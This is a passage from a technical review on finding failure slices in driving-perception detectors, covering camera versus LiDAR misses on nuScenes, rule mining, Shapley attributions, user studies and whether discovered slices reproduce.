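| Car | 23.0% | 19.6% | 5.3% | 52.1% |
| Truck | 26.4% | 24.2% | 2.9% | 46.5% |
| Pedestrian | 37.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 28.4% |
| Bicycle | 46.0% | 18.5% | 14.2% | 21.3% |
| Traffic cone | 38.7% | 14.3% | 16.8% | 30.2% |
| 0–10 m | 5.2% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 70.9% |
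| 10–30 m | 19.7% | 22.8% | 11.3% | 46.2% |
| 30–50 m | 35.2% | 26.9% | 7.7% | 30.2% |
| Over 50 m | 58.3% | 18.8% | 3.8% | 19.1% |

The camera alone finds 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. Differences in distance can't explain the whole gap. If only the distance band mattered, every class would have a camera-only rate between 3.8% and 11.3%, the lowest and highest rates of the four bands, but both classes fall outside this range. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to physical size, because a small object returns few laser points but may still be clear in an image.

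They also stress that camera-only detections peak at 10 to 30 metres, a range where designers usually rely on LiDAR. But the peak is only 0.9 points above the rate for closer objects, and LiDAR-only detections are twice as common as camera-only ones in that range.

Neither detector found 58.3% of the objects beyond 50 metres, but the official nuScenes scoring excludes objects at that distance. It counts vehicles up to 50 metres away, pedestrians and two-wheelers up to 40, and cones and barriers up to 30, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026). About 122,000 validation objects are in range, so roughly a third of the objects in the study fall outside the benchmark, and finding them does not improve the score. The published shares imply that about a fifth of the objects are more than 50 metres away, and that these account for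 about 40% of the objects that neither detector found. Without the objects beyond 50 metres, the overall rate would fall from 31.2% to about 24%.

### Support, confidence and lift

Association-rule mining began as a way to find products that customers buy together. A rule has the form "if X, then Y". Here X is a combination of attributes and Y is one of the four outcomes. Three numbers describe it:

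- Support is the share of all objects that have both X and Y.
- Confidence is the share of the objects with X that also have Y.
- Lift is the confidence divided by the share of all objects that have Y. A lift of 1 means that X makes no difference.

One rule in the study links far, sparsely scanned pedestrians to the outcome "neither", with a support of 0.031, a confidence of 0.82 and a lift of 2.63. Both detectors missed about 5,800 of the roughly 7,100 pedestrians in this slice. Those 5,800 are 3.1% of all 187,544 objects and about a tenth of the 58,500 that neither detector found. The lift is the slice's miss rate, 0.82, divided by the overall miss rate in the table, 0.312. SliceLine also uses this ratio in its score.

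Cao and colleagues mine rules over distance, number of laser points on the object, visibility and class. They divide distance at 10, 30 and 50 metres and the number of points at 5, 20 and 50. They then use the FP-Growth algorithm to find combinations that are frequent enough, and keep the 247 rules with a confidence of at least 0.5.

Thresholds on support and confidence can select rules whose condition makes the outcome less likely, which means a lift below 1. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) cites a standard dataset on which this was true of all the top 197 million rules. It can happen when an outcome is common. If a detector finds 90% of all objects, a condition that lowers the rate to 80% still passes a confidence threshold of 0.5. It can't happen in this study, because no outcome has a base rate above 37.8%, so every rule has a lift of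 at least 1.3.

However, the same threshold is very strict for rare outcomes. A camera-only rule needs a lift of at least 5.8, so the 16.8% rate for cones is too low to produce a rule by itself. A rule for nearby cones with very few laser points does pass, with a lift of 7.79 (a confidence of 0.67).

### Rules that rest on five objects

The minimum support is five objects, or 0.003% of the nuScenes data. SliceLine's default minimum of 1% would be 1,875 objects.

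Rules that match this few objects can easily arise by chance. Suppose ten objects match a condition that has nothing to do with detection. At the base rate of 31.2%, there is a 17% chance that at least five of them were missed by both detectors, which is enough for a rule. Four distances, four point counts, four visibility levels and, say, ten classes allow 1,374 conditions. Many will match thousands of objects, but a few will match only a handful. Cao and colleagues report significance tests for each attribute's association with the outcome, but not for the individual rules.

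The five objects may even be one object labeled five times. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) consists of 20-second scenes labeled twice a second, so a parked car can appear about 40 times, and five appearances take two seconds. If the ten objects in the example were one car in ten successive frames, each detector would probably either find it nearly every time or miss it nearly every time. The chance of a spurious rule would then be closer to 31%.

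Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how much this repetition matters. They tested whether a LiDAR detector that stayed within a limit on false detections in one condition, such as clear weather, also stayed within it in another, such as rain. When they treated every frame as independent, 168 of 240 tests gave a clear answer, but only 5 did when they treated each continuous recording as one observation. The rule about far pedestrians covers thousands of objects and is surely not due to chance, but its effective sample is much smaller than 7,100.

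### Why the attributions differ by distance

Rules need fixed bins, so Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict an object's outcome from its attributes. They then used Shapley values to divide each prediction among the attributes. An attribute's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that attribute is revealed, over all orders in which the attributes could be revealed. Until an attribute is revealed, the calculation fills in values from a reference group of other objects, and the choice of group can change the result considerably.

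Suppose the predicted probability that neither detector finds an object is 0.05 if the object is near and has many laser points, 0.20 if it is far with many points or near with few, and 0.60 if it is far with few. If the reference group is half near objects with many points and half far objects with few, the average prediction is 0.325. The prediction for a far pedestrian with few points is 0.275 higher, and distance and point count are each assigned half of that difference. But this calculation uses predictions for far pedestrians with as many points as a nearby truck, and no such pedestrians exist. If the reference group contains only far objects, three-quarters of them with few points, the average prediction is 0.50. The difference is then 0.10, all of it assigned to point count.

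The study therefore compares each object only with others in its own distance band. The attribute with the largest share of the attribution was point count within 10 metres (0.36), class at 10 to 30 metres (0.23), box volume at 30 to 50 metres (0.34) and distance beyond 50 metres (0.40). A single ranking for all objects puts point count first, distance second and class third, an order that doesn't hold in any band. The leading attributes stayed the same when Cao and colleagues moved the boundaries to 5, 20 and 40 metres or to 15, 35 and 55.

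Part of this pattern follows from the method. Distance varies little within a narrow band, so it can't explain much there, but it can vary more in the last band, which has no upper limit. The last band also contains the objects that the benchmark doesn't score. If a detector stopped reporting objects at a certain range, distance would look decisive there.

The attributions also depend on how well the classifier predicts the outcomes. Its F1 score was 0.81 for "neither" but only 0.45 for "camera only", so the explanations for camera-only detections are the least reliable.

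### Other detectors and datasets

The labels describe a pair of detectors, so Cao and colleagues repeated the analysis with weaker ones. The camera-only rates changed a lot, but the ratio between pedestrians and cars hardly did:

| Camera detector | Dataset | Pedestrians, camera only | Cars, camera only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | nuScenes | 6.4% | 2.6% | 2.5 |
| BEVFormer | nuScenes | 9.5% | 3.7% | 2.6 |
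| StreamPETR | nuScenes | 13.7% | 5.3% | 2.6 |
| StreamPETR | KITTI | 11.2% | 3.8% | 2.9 |
| StreamPETR | Waymo | 14.8% | 5.1% | 2.9 |

The difference between small and large objects is therefore the best-supported finding. A classifier trained on nuScenes also reached 90% to 91% of the F1 score of classifiers retrained on KITTI and Waymo. The peak at 10 to 30 metres and the interaction between distance and point count are supported only by nuScenes data.

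Some findings are probably specific to one vehicle. LiDAR recall was 20 points higher than camera recall for objects behind the car, but only 7 points higher for objects in front. Cao and colleagues suspect the rear camera's wider lens is the cause. According to Caesar and colleagues, all six cameras have images 1,600 pixels wide, but the rear one covers 110 degrees and the others 70, so a pedestrian behind the car occupies fewer pixels than one at the same distance in front.

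### Feeding the result back into fusion models

Fusion models combine camera and LiDAR data and learn how much weight to give each. Cao and colleagues built a map that uses distance, direction and the current density of laser points to predict each sensor's recall at every position around the vehicle. An added layer multiplies the model's weight for each sensor by that sensor's predicted recall raised to a learned power.

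| Fusion model | mAP before | mAP with the map |
|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 67.5% | 68.8% |
| BEVFusion | 68.5% | 69.6% |
| FUTR3D | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| GAFusion | 72.1% | 72.2% |

The best model, GAFusion, already adapts its weights to the scene, and its gain was not significant. For BEVFusion, fine-tuning without the map added 0.3 points, so the map accounts for about 0.8 of the total 1.1-point gain. A map based only on distance and direction added 0.2 points over the original model, and adding laser point density raised that gain to 0.6. A random map lowered the score.

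These controls show that the map contains useful information, but they don't test the 247 rules, because the map doesn't use them. The map comes from separate regressions on the nuScenes training scenes. StreamPETR and TransFusion-L probably trained on the same scenes, so the map may overstate how reliable the two models are elsewhere.

### Preselected factors and the rain label

All of the mined attributes describe the object or its position relative to the car. Cao and colleagues left out weather and light because these are the same for a whole scene and can't explain why the camera found one pedestrian in a rainy frame and missed another. The camera could still miss objects more often in rain, though, and a vehicle can avoid rain more easily than it can avoid distant pedestrians.

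In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024) studied factors they had chosen in advance, including distance, occlusion, posture, speed, location, time of day and weather, which they took from the dataset's rain label and measurements from the nearest weather station. They related each factor to the errors of three camera and three LiDAR detectors on nuScenes pedestrians, using rank correlations, mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence) and Shapley values from a model that predicts the errors.

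Distance, apparent size and occlusion mattered most for the camera detectors. The LiDAR detectors missed standing, sitting and lying pedestrians more often than moving ones. The newer database has no attribute for movement, so rule mining could not have found this weakness there.

The rain label had minimal influence on detection, which Kuznietsov and colleagues attribute to the data. Rainfall never exceeded 3.4 mm per hour, while heavy rain starts at about 6 mm per hour, and visibility never fell below 6.3 kilometres. The weather data are also constant within a scene, so about 6,000 frames provide only 150 separate weather records.

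Both studies tested TransFusion-L on the nuScenes validation set, but its pedestrian recall was 85% in the older one and 49% in the newer. The older study, by Kuznietsov and colleagues, accepted any detection within 2 metres of the pedestrian and used a confidence threshold of 0.14, while Cao and colleagues used an IoU threshold of 0.3 and a confidence threshold of 0.3. At that IoU threshold, a box for a pedestrian with a footprint of 70 by 70 centimetres fails if it is more than 38 centimetres off to one side, whereas a box for a car 4.5 metres long can be 2.4 metres too far forward and still pass. Caesar and colleagues chose distance matching for the official nuScenes scoring partly for this reason. Many of the pedestrians "found by neither" may therefore have had a box close by, or one with a confidence below 0.3. Cao and colleagues varied both thresholds, and the top rules overlapped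 with the originals by at least 71%, but they didn't try distance matching or a confidence threshold as low as 0.14.

The rain label has only a weak effect on pedestrians, but other results suggest that rain matters more than this implies. *BEVFusion* (2022) reports that its fusion model beat a LiDAR-only detector by 10.7 points of mAP in rain, and attributes the LiDAR detector's difficulties to sensor noise. Patel and Jung found that the share of a LiDAR detector's car boxes that were wrong rose from 33% in clear weather to 42% in rain, although the rain scenes also differ in location and traffic.

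Such differences can even reverse the apparent effect of weather. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that five LiDAR detectors recognised cars better in heavier snow. Cars in the heavy-snow frames returned more laser points, though falling snow did some harm on one of the two datasets, where filtering out the snowflakes improved detection. A rule miner with only a snowfall label would have produced a rule that heavy snow improves detection.

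Adding the rain label to the nuScenes rules would be easy, but it would worsen the problem of repeated objects. Patel and Jung count 968 daytime rain frames in the validation set. At about 31 objects per frame, a rain rule could draw on some 30,000 objects, easily enough to pass any support threshold, but those objects all come from 24 scenes.

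## Whether people can tell what a discovered slice contains

A mined rule such as "far pedestrian with few laser points" already describes its slice, but a person has to work out what the images in a cluster from Domino or Spotlight have in common. Johnson and colleagues ran a controlled study of how well people do this and checked each answer against the model.

### Fifteen people and sixty slices

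The tested model was a small image network trained on COCO. The paper calls it an object detector, but it only names the kinds of object in a photograph and doesn't draw boxes around them. Johnson and colleagues chose five kinds (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on the photographs containing each kind, so every error was a missed object. They took the top four slices per object from each algorithm, 40 in total. As a baseline, they added 20 groups of randomly chosen photographs in which the model had missed the object.

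The participants were 15 computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 groups without knowing where they came from, and three people saw each group. For each group, the screen showed 20 photographs with the model's errors outlined in red. Participants wrote one hypothesis describing the kind of photograph on which they believed the model failed, marked the photographs that fitted it, and rated how hard the group was to describe. This gave 180 hypotheses.

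To check a hypothesis such as "giraffes with zebras", the researchers used CLIP to rank the test photographs of giraffes by similarity to the phrase. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched it. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of a giraffe". They left out 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs.

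Of the remaining 136 hypotheses, 70 were correct, or 51%. The table also gives the results of two other checks, which are explained below.

| Source of the group | Photographs that fitted the description (of 20) | Correct, main check | Correct, second check | Correct, third check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% | 89% |

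Domino's slices helped people clearly more than the baseline of random errors did. PlaneSpot's lead over the baseline was not statistically significant in any of the three checks. Participants found both algorithms' slices easier to describe than the random groups. People who looked through the unsorted errors were right 35% of the time.

The percentages depend heavily on the check. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first, and these are easier for the model. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 most typical photographs but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The second check therefore compared against the model's accuracy on all photographs of the object, which made it harder for a hypothesis to pass. The third check used the same comparison but searched for photographs that fitted the hypothesis better than they fitted the object's plain name. This found more fitting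 photographs, but the model also did worse on them. Domino's success rate ranged from 53% to 89% depending on the check, but the order of the three sources never changed.

### Where people went wrong

Participants could describe a slice's photographs well and still be wrong about the model. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about the two algorithms' slices. The correlation between the number of fitting photographs and correctness was 0.06, practically zero. Several earlier papers judged slice-discovery methods by whether their authors could find a theme in the images, and this result suggests that such judgements are weak evidence of where the model fails.

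People also disagreed about what the slices contained. All three participants gave the same description for only 10 of the 40 slices, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 12 slices, they gave three different descriptions. These counts are lenient, because two descriptions counted as the same if either of two annotators thought they were. Of the 120 pairs of descriptions, 48 counted as the same, and the annotators disagreed on 22 of those.

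The instructions asked participants for a single concept per slice. In a pilot study without this rule, participants often joined two concepts, as in "silhouetted giraffe or giraffe with striped animal". Such answers may have been more accurate for slices that had merged two weaknesses, as often happened in Plumb and colleagues' experiments. A description can also be too vague to show which photographs qualify, as in Johnson and colleagues' example of stop signs "far away from the camera".

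Engineers who know street scenes might be better at telling what a slice contains than students were with images of giraffes. The driving experts' ratings of VISLIX don't show whether this is true, because nobody checked the explanations on new images.

### Slices that collect only the failures

Suppose a detector misses 200 of the 2,000 bicycles in a test set (10%) and 40 of the 500 that are standing at a kerb (8%), so it does slightly better on kerb bicycles than on the others. A slice-discovery method returns 20 images of bicycles at a kerb, and the detector missed the bicycle in 16 of them. Someone looking only at this slice could conclude that the detector misses 80% of bicycles at kerbs. The slice is misleading because it is incomplete. It leaves out the other 480 kerb bicycles, of which the detector found 95%.

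This slice meets both requirements of the formal problem, high error and coherence. Neither requirement concerns the images that fit the same description but are not in the slice. Johnson and colleagues consider this incompleteness a natural result of using algorithms built to return groups with many errors. Such an algorithm is more likely to include a kerb bicycle that the detector missed than one that it found.

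The 16 missed bicycles may still have a common cause. Perhaps a parked car hid the front wheel in most of the images, and the person who described the slice noticed the kerb instead, which made the description too broad. Or the misses may have nothing in common, and the search gathered them from a large, ordinary group, so there is no weakness to describe. Measuring the miss rate on all kerb bicycles would show that the description is wrong, but someone would have to look at the images again to find the hidden wheels.

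This is less of a problem for methods that start from a stated condition. SWD and HiBug2 compute the error over every object with the relevant labels, whether or not the detector found it, so their slices leave out objects only where labels are wrong or missing.

### Building the complete slice from a description

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses to be checked and presents SemSlicer, a tool for doing so. The user enters a condition, and a language model turns it into a yes-or-no question. A stronger model can label eight examples to guide the answers. A smaller, cheaper model then answers the question for every item in the dataset, and the items with a "yes" form the slice. Selection ignores whether the model being tested was right, so the slice includes its successes as well as its errors.

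Yang and colleagues tested their tool SemSlicer only on text, using 26 conditions whose correct slices were already known. The best fully automatic version reached an average F1 score of 71.6%, and a version in which a person also wrote and edited the question reached 75.9%. Scores for single conditions ranged from 30% for comments that mention men to 97% for book reviews. Labelling 6,000 comments cost about $1.70 per condition, compared with an estimated $432 for paid human annotators.

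Imperfect slices were mostly good enough to tell whether a model underperformed. Models did significantly worse than average on 7 of the 26 true slices, and they also did worse on SemSlicer's versions of those seven. Labelling errors alone produced one false weakness. A hate-speech classifier was right on 70.6% of the comments about gay people, close to its overall 69.4%, but on only 63.8% of the comments in SemSlicer's version of that slice.

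Stating the condition can take several attempts. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher wanted texts about power imbalance between genders, and a second run with that condition gave a much better slice. Similarly, an engineer who asks for "pedestrians at a kerb" may discover that they really care about pedestrians about to step off it.

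A model that handles both images and text could do the same for driving data, much as GH-ESD scores objects against phrases. But SemSlicer's false alarm shows that labelling errors can make a slice look weak when it isn't, as well as hide a real weakness.

### Unnamed slices on CelebA

Gannamaneni and colleagues compared clustering methods with attribute rules on CelebA, using the classifier that often answered "artifact" for people in hats. The five worst slices from a rule search over the dataset's human labels all involved hats. The researchers compared these with the top slice from each of Domino, Spotlight and SVM-FD, which looks for a direction in CLIP's embedding space that separates a model's errors from its correct answers.

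The measure of agreement was the Jaccard coefficient, the number of photographs two slices share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two slices of 100 photographs each, with 50 in common, score 50/150, or 0.33.

| Method | Photographs in top slice | Error rate in slice | Share of all the model's misses | Overlap with the five worst attribute slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 64% | 0.13 to 0.24 |
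| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 33% | 0.31 to 0.32 |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | 24% | 0.11 to 0.16 |

Gannamaneni and colleagues doubt that Domino's slice is useful, since a single concept is unlikely to explain 64% of a model's misses. They also found Domino's descriptions too generic to show what was special about a slice. Spotlight gives no descriptions. SVM-FD's description mentioned hats, but not the combinations with the highest error, such as women in hats. The researchers compared sample images from each top slice with images from the rest of the data, and found it hard to say what set the slice apart. This was their own judgement, and their paper proposes a rival method.

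The overlap figures make Spotlight look worse than it was. The fifth attribute slice, people in hats who are not bald, has 9,795 photographs. Even if all of Spotlight's 4,050 photographs belonged to it, the coefficient would be only 0.41. The reported 0.31 implies that about 3,300 of them did, so roughly 80% of Spotlight's slice showed hat wearers who are not bald. The slice was incomplete, however, and exaggerated a real weakness of the classifier. The error rate was 92% in Spotlight's slice but 44% among all hat wearers who are not bald.

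The published error rates and shares for SVM-FD are consistent only if the method ran on about half of the photographs. If the attribute slices came from the full set, that difference alone would lower SVM-FD's overlap with them.

A low overlap can also mean that a method has found a failure that the attributes don't name, as Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge. Domino may have done so. Its slice contains about 7,200 of the model's roughly 11,300 misses, but hat wearers who are not bald account for only about 4,300, so at least 2,900 of the misses in the slice must come from outside that group. Some of these may involve hair, because the classifier's other common wrong answer was "pompadour", and baldness was the only one of the nine attributes in the search that concerned the hair on a person's head. But engineers can't collect more data for a slice, or exclude it from an operating domain,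 until they know what it contains.

### Explanations from the model's own concepts

*CB-SLICE* presents a method of the same name that takes its explanations from a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and then classifies the image using only those predictions. If such a model mistakes a land bird for a water bird, either it predicted some of the concepts incorrectly or it mapped correct concepts to the wrong class.

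CB-SLICE first looks for the concepts that matter most in the misclassified images. It sets one concept at a time to "absent" and then to "present", and measures how far the answer moves:

T = (1 − c) · D(y₀ ‖ y) + c · D(y₁ ‖ y)

Here c is the predicted probability that the concept is present, y is the original distribution over the possible answers, and y₀ and y₁ are the distributions after setting the concept to absent or present. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 80% to "water bird" and 90% to the concept that the bird is of medium size. Setting the concept to absent would lower "water bird" to 30%, and setting it to present would raise it to 82%. The two divergences are 0.58 and 0.001, so T is about 0.06. If the concept's probability were 99% and the divergences stayed the same,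 T would be only 0.007. The score therefore gives little weight to concepts that the model gets wrong with high confidence, which an engineer would surely want to know about.

The method keeps the highest-scoring concepts for each class and clusters the misclassified images by the model's predictions for those concepts. It then repeats the test on the clusters. The concepts whose change would most affect an image's cluster membership become the slice's keywords. Each keyword is marked as present or absent and as correctly or incorrectly predicted.

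These are the precision at 10 scores on four benchmarks with known error slices, for models that learned the concepts and the final answer together:

| Benchmark | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| CelebA faces | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

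CB-SLICE leads on all four, but its concept lists included the properties that define the known slices, such as the background behind the bird or the red colour of some digits. The test doesn't show how it would do if the cause of a failure were missing from the list.

The evidence for the explanations themselves consists of examples, some of them convincing. In the digit images, CB-SLICE found that the model read a "3" on the right as a "2", a weakness that nobody had planted. In the bird images, the model correctly classified roughly 80% of land birds photographed over water, so the background alone could not explain the errors. The keywords for one slice pointed to land birds that the model had wrongly labelled "medium size". In the data, 94% of medium-sized birds are water birds, which would explain the confusion. No user study tested whether such keywords lead people to correct hypotheses.

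The slice descriptions are still incomplete because CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified images. Every slice therefore has an error rate of 100%, and readers can't tell from the keywords how often the model correctly classifies images with the same concepts. Someone would have to collect those images and measure the model's error rate on them.

The larger drawback of CB-SLICE is that it requires a concept bottleneck model, which needs concept labels for its training images (112 labels for parts and features of the birds, 39 for the faces). CB-SLICE works less well if the labels are wrong or the list of concepts is incomplete. None of the four benchmarks involves driving or object detection. A carmaker could train a concept bottleneck model on top of an existing network, but the explanations would then describe that model's errors, which might differ from those of the detector in the car.

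## Whether the same slices would be found again

A slice can have a clear and correct description and still be a chance result of one test. A carmaker that bars its vehicles from driving in some condition because of a slice relies on that finding for months or years, while the test recordings, the detector and the streets all change. A finding is more trustworthy if it recurs with a new sample of test data, a new run of the search, a new version of the detector, and a new place or season. Published experiments cover some of these changes much more than others.

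### How many slices appear by chance

Suppose engineers describe every object with nine yes-or-no attributes. That gives 18 single conditions and 144 pairs, or 162 slices, the same number as in the synthetic test of SWD by Gannamaneni and colleagues. Suppose also that each slice has 100 objects and that the detector's true error is 10% in all of them, so no slice is truly weak. The number of misses in a slice then averages 10, with a standard deviation of 3, and about 7% of slices have 15 or more. SWD's usual cut-off is 1.5 times the average error, so on average about 12 of the 162 slices would count as weak by chance. Slices that share objects tend to have high or low error together, which makes this number vary more between test sets but doesn't change its average.

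Most of these accidental slices would not be found again in a fresh test set. The 12 slices have an average error of about 16% in the first set because the search picked them for their high error. On 100 new objects each, they would average 10%, and usually at most one would be found again. If instead five of the 162 slices were truly weak, with an error of 25%, the first list would have about 16 slices, 11 of them accidental. About six would be found again, including the five truly weak ones.

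Selecting slices for their high measured error also exaggerates real weaknesses. A slice with a true error of 15% passes the cut-off about 54% of the time, and when it does, its measured error averages between 17% and 18%. An engineer who estimates a slice's error rate from the same data used to find it will therefore tend to overstate the rate.

The number of chance findings that get through also depends on the ranking rule. Under SliceLine's score, with SWD's weight of 0.95, a slice of 100 objects needs an error of just under 15% to pass if the whole set has 1,000 objects, but 62% if it has 10,000. A large test set therefore excludes nearly all chance findings, but also any moderate weakness that affects only 100 objects.

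### Slice Finder's control for many tests

Testing every slice for significance removes only some of the accidental ones. In the example, Welch's t-test at the 5% level filters out slices with 15 or 16 misses but keeps those with 17 or more, which leaves about three accidental slices. Chung and colleagues point out that eight such tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and that a search may involve thousands of tests. *AutoSlicer* (2022), a later slice search for large datasets, takes a significance threshold and a minimum slice size as inputs. With any fixed threshold, the expected number of false alarms grows with the number of slices tested.

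The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 162 slices would then need at least 26 misses. A slice with a true error of 20%, twice the average, would have only about a 9% chance of reaching that number.

Slice Finder uses a less severe method, α-investing, which treats the permitted error probability as a budget. Suppose the budget starts at 0.05. A test at level a uses up a/(1 − a) if the slice is not significant, so four failed tests at the 0.01 level leave just under 0.01. A significant slice adds a fixed amount back to the budget. A long run of failures therefore forces stricter tests. The number of tests doesn't have to be set in advance, which suits a search that generates slices as it goes. The method roughly limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. The order of testing matters because early slices have the full budget.

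Slice Finder's minimum effect size also helps exclude ordinary slices that look bad by chance. In the example, 15 misses correspond to an effect size of 0.15, below the 0.2 that counts as small by a common rule of thumb. A threshold of 0.4 would require 25 misses, which an ordinary slice reaches about once in 75,000 tries. But like the simple correction, this threshold would reject most slices with a true error of 20%.

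### Why driving data contain fewer objects than they seem to

All of these calculations treat every object as separate evidence, although a dataset such as nuScenes labels the same parked car again and again. The effective sample size is the number of unrelated objects that would measure the error rate as precisely as the n related ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here m is the number of labelled objects the slice has in each scene, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's errors on two objects in the same scene. If ρ is 0, errors in a scene are unrelated and n_eff equals n. If ρ is 1, the detector finds all the objects in a scene or misses them all, and n_eff is the number of scenes.

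A slice with 2,000 labelled pedestrians from 50 scenes, 40 per scene, and a ρ of 0.5 has an effective sample size of 2,000 / 20.5, or about 98. If the true miss rate is 10%, the standard error is 3.0 points, compared with 0.7 points for 2,000 unrelated pedestrians. A measured rate of 15% would be 1.6 standard errors above the true rate instead of 7.5. A search over 162 slices like this one would find roughly a dozen with a rate that high by chance, although a table of results would show 2,000 pedestrians for each.

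The value of ρ depends on the detector and the condition, so engineers have to estimate it. Few results may remain clear once each recording counts as one observation, as in Patel and Jung's tests. Gannamaneni and colleagues count every cropped pedestrian as one sample. This way of counting does less harm on BDD100K, which has one labelled frame per video, although pedestrians in the same frame still share the light, the weather and the camera. The problem fully affects rules mined from nuScenes.

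MCSD gives the best evidence that a model's weakness on a slice persists on new test data. It found a pedestrian slice in BDD100K, and the model also performed poorly on separate test images. But Yu and colleagues chose those images because they resembled the slice, so the experiment doesn't show that a second search, on new images, would have found the same kind of slice.

### Repeating the search with other seeds, labels and prompts

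Many searches have a random element, such as the starting point of a clustering algorithm. *CB-SLICE* reports five runs with different random seeds on its four image benchmarks. For the models that learned concepts and answers together, Domino's precision at 10 had a standard deviation of only 0.04 to 0.06. The contents of its slices varied more. On the bird images, an average of 24% of the best-matching slice belonged to the known error slice, with a standard deviation of 17 points, so a single run could return almost entirely unrelated images or a fair share of the right ones. These scores measure how well each run recovers a known slice, not how much the slices from different runs overlap, so two runs with the same score can return different images.

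Changing the labels can also reorder the slices. On CelebA, a rule search with human labels ranked women in hats as the worst slice, while SWD, which used CLIP's labels, ranked them third. SWD ranked people in hats who aren't smiling second, but they ranked ninth with human labels. The set of slices changed less than their order, as the six worst by human labels were all among SWD's seven worst.

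When a method gets its hypotheses from a language model, the slices it finds also depend on what the hypotheses are based on. Zhang and colleagues report that in GH-ESD, phrases from general knowledge and phrases from image captions led to findings that overlapped by only 14%.

Aich, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *What to Test Next*, measured how much a language model's answers vary when the request stays the same. They studied driving models that answer questions about road scenes, to find which untested combinations of conditions engineers should test next. Each combination fixes eight properties, including weather, time of day, road type and traffic density. They gave GPT-5.2 each of 15 requests ten times and compared the resulting lists pair by pair.

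The average Jaccard overlap was 0.027. Two lists of ten combinations with one in common have an overlap of 0.053, so lists of that length would typically share one or none. When GPT-5.2 only interpreted the request and a fixed formula ranked the untested combinations, the overlap was 0.957.

The formula always gives the same ranking for the same input, so most of that improvement follows from the design. A reproducible list isn't necessarily right, since a formula that returned the same ten harmless conditions every time would also score 1. The 0.027 figure also exaggerates the disagreement, because two combinations that differ only in whether the road is wet or dry count as entirely different. Even so, a safety team that asks a language model once what to test probably won't be able to reproduce the list the next day.

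Reproducible ranking still depends on reliable labels. Aich and colleagues asked four experts to check machine-made labels for 100 examples. On average, two experts agreed on 83% of the judgements, but Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24. Kappa can be low despite high agreement if the experts accepted most of the labels, because two people who nearly always say "correct" will often agree by chance.

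### New versions of the detector

Carmakers update their detectors, and training is partly random. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes repeated training runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, that differed only in their random seeds. The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, but some exceeded 95%, making over 10% fewer errors than average. A slice has far fewer images than the whole test set, so its error rate will usually vary more from one training run to the next.

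Chen and colleagues tested four detectors on KITTI and found a large overlap between the detectors' worst slices, which suggests that some difficult conditions persist across models. But when they repaired a model on one error slice, its accuracy also rose on other error slices that shared a tag with the first. They conclude that different slices are not necessarily separate bugs. One repair may therefore remove several slices from a list of error slices, so engineers need to repeat the search after every update.

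A slice-discovery method can also be more or less reliable depending on the model it examines. *CB-SLICE* repeats its experiment on bird images with a different image network inside the tested model. With the second network, Domino's precision at 10 fell from 0.53 to 0.42 for an ordinary classifier, and from 0.72 to 0.51 for a concept model trained in two steps. CB-SLICE scored 0.78 with the first network and 0.79 with the second.

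Chung and colleagues suggest searching directly for slices that an update made worse, using the new model's loss minus the old one's. A pedestrian then counts as 1 if only the new version misses them, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. In the example at the start, both versions missed 600 of 10,000 pedestrians, so the average difference is zero overall. Among the 800 half-hidden pedestrians in the dark, misses rose from 240 to 300, an average difference of 0.075, so a search on these differences could find the group.

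### Other places and seasons

There is least evidence on whether the same slices would be found again in a different place or season. The detector tested on BDD100K and the segmentation model tested on Cityscapes shared none of their top five slices, although "adult", "dark clothing" and "not blurry" appear in both lists. The BDD100K videos come from the United States and the Cityscapes images mostly from Germany, but the model, the task and the quality of CLIP's labels also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of place. Cao and colleagues found that small objects remained the camera's relative strength on three datasets.

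A direct test would find a slice in data from one city or season and measure the same detector on that slice in data from another. The experiments described for SWD, MCSD, VISLIX, HiBug2 and GH-ESD don't include such a test. This matters because how often conditions occur together varies between cities and seasons. If people wear darker coats in winter, when more driving happens in the dark, "dark clothing" may appear as a weak slice in winter data and disappear in summer, even though the detector has no difficulty with dark clothing itself.

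### Whether the named condition causes the failure

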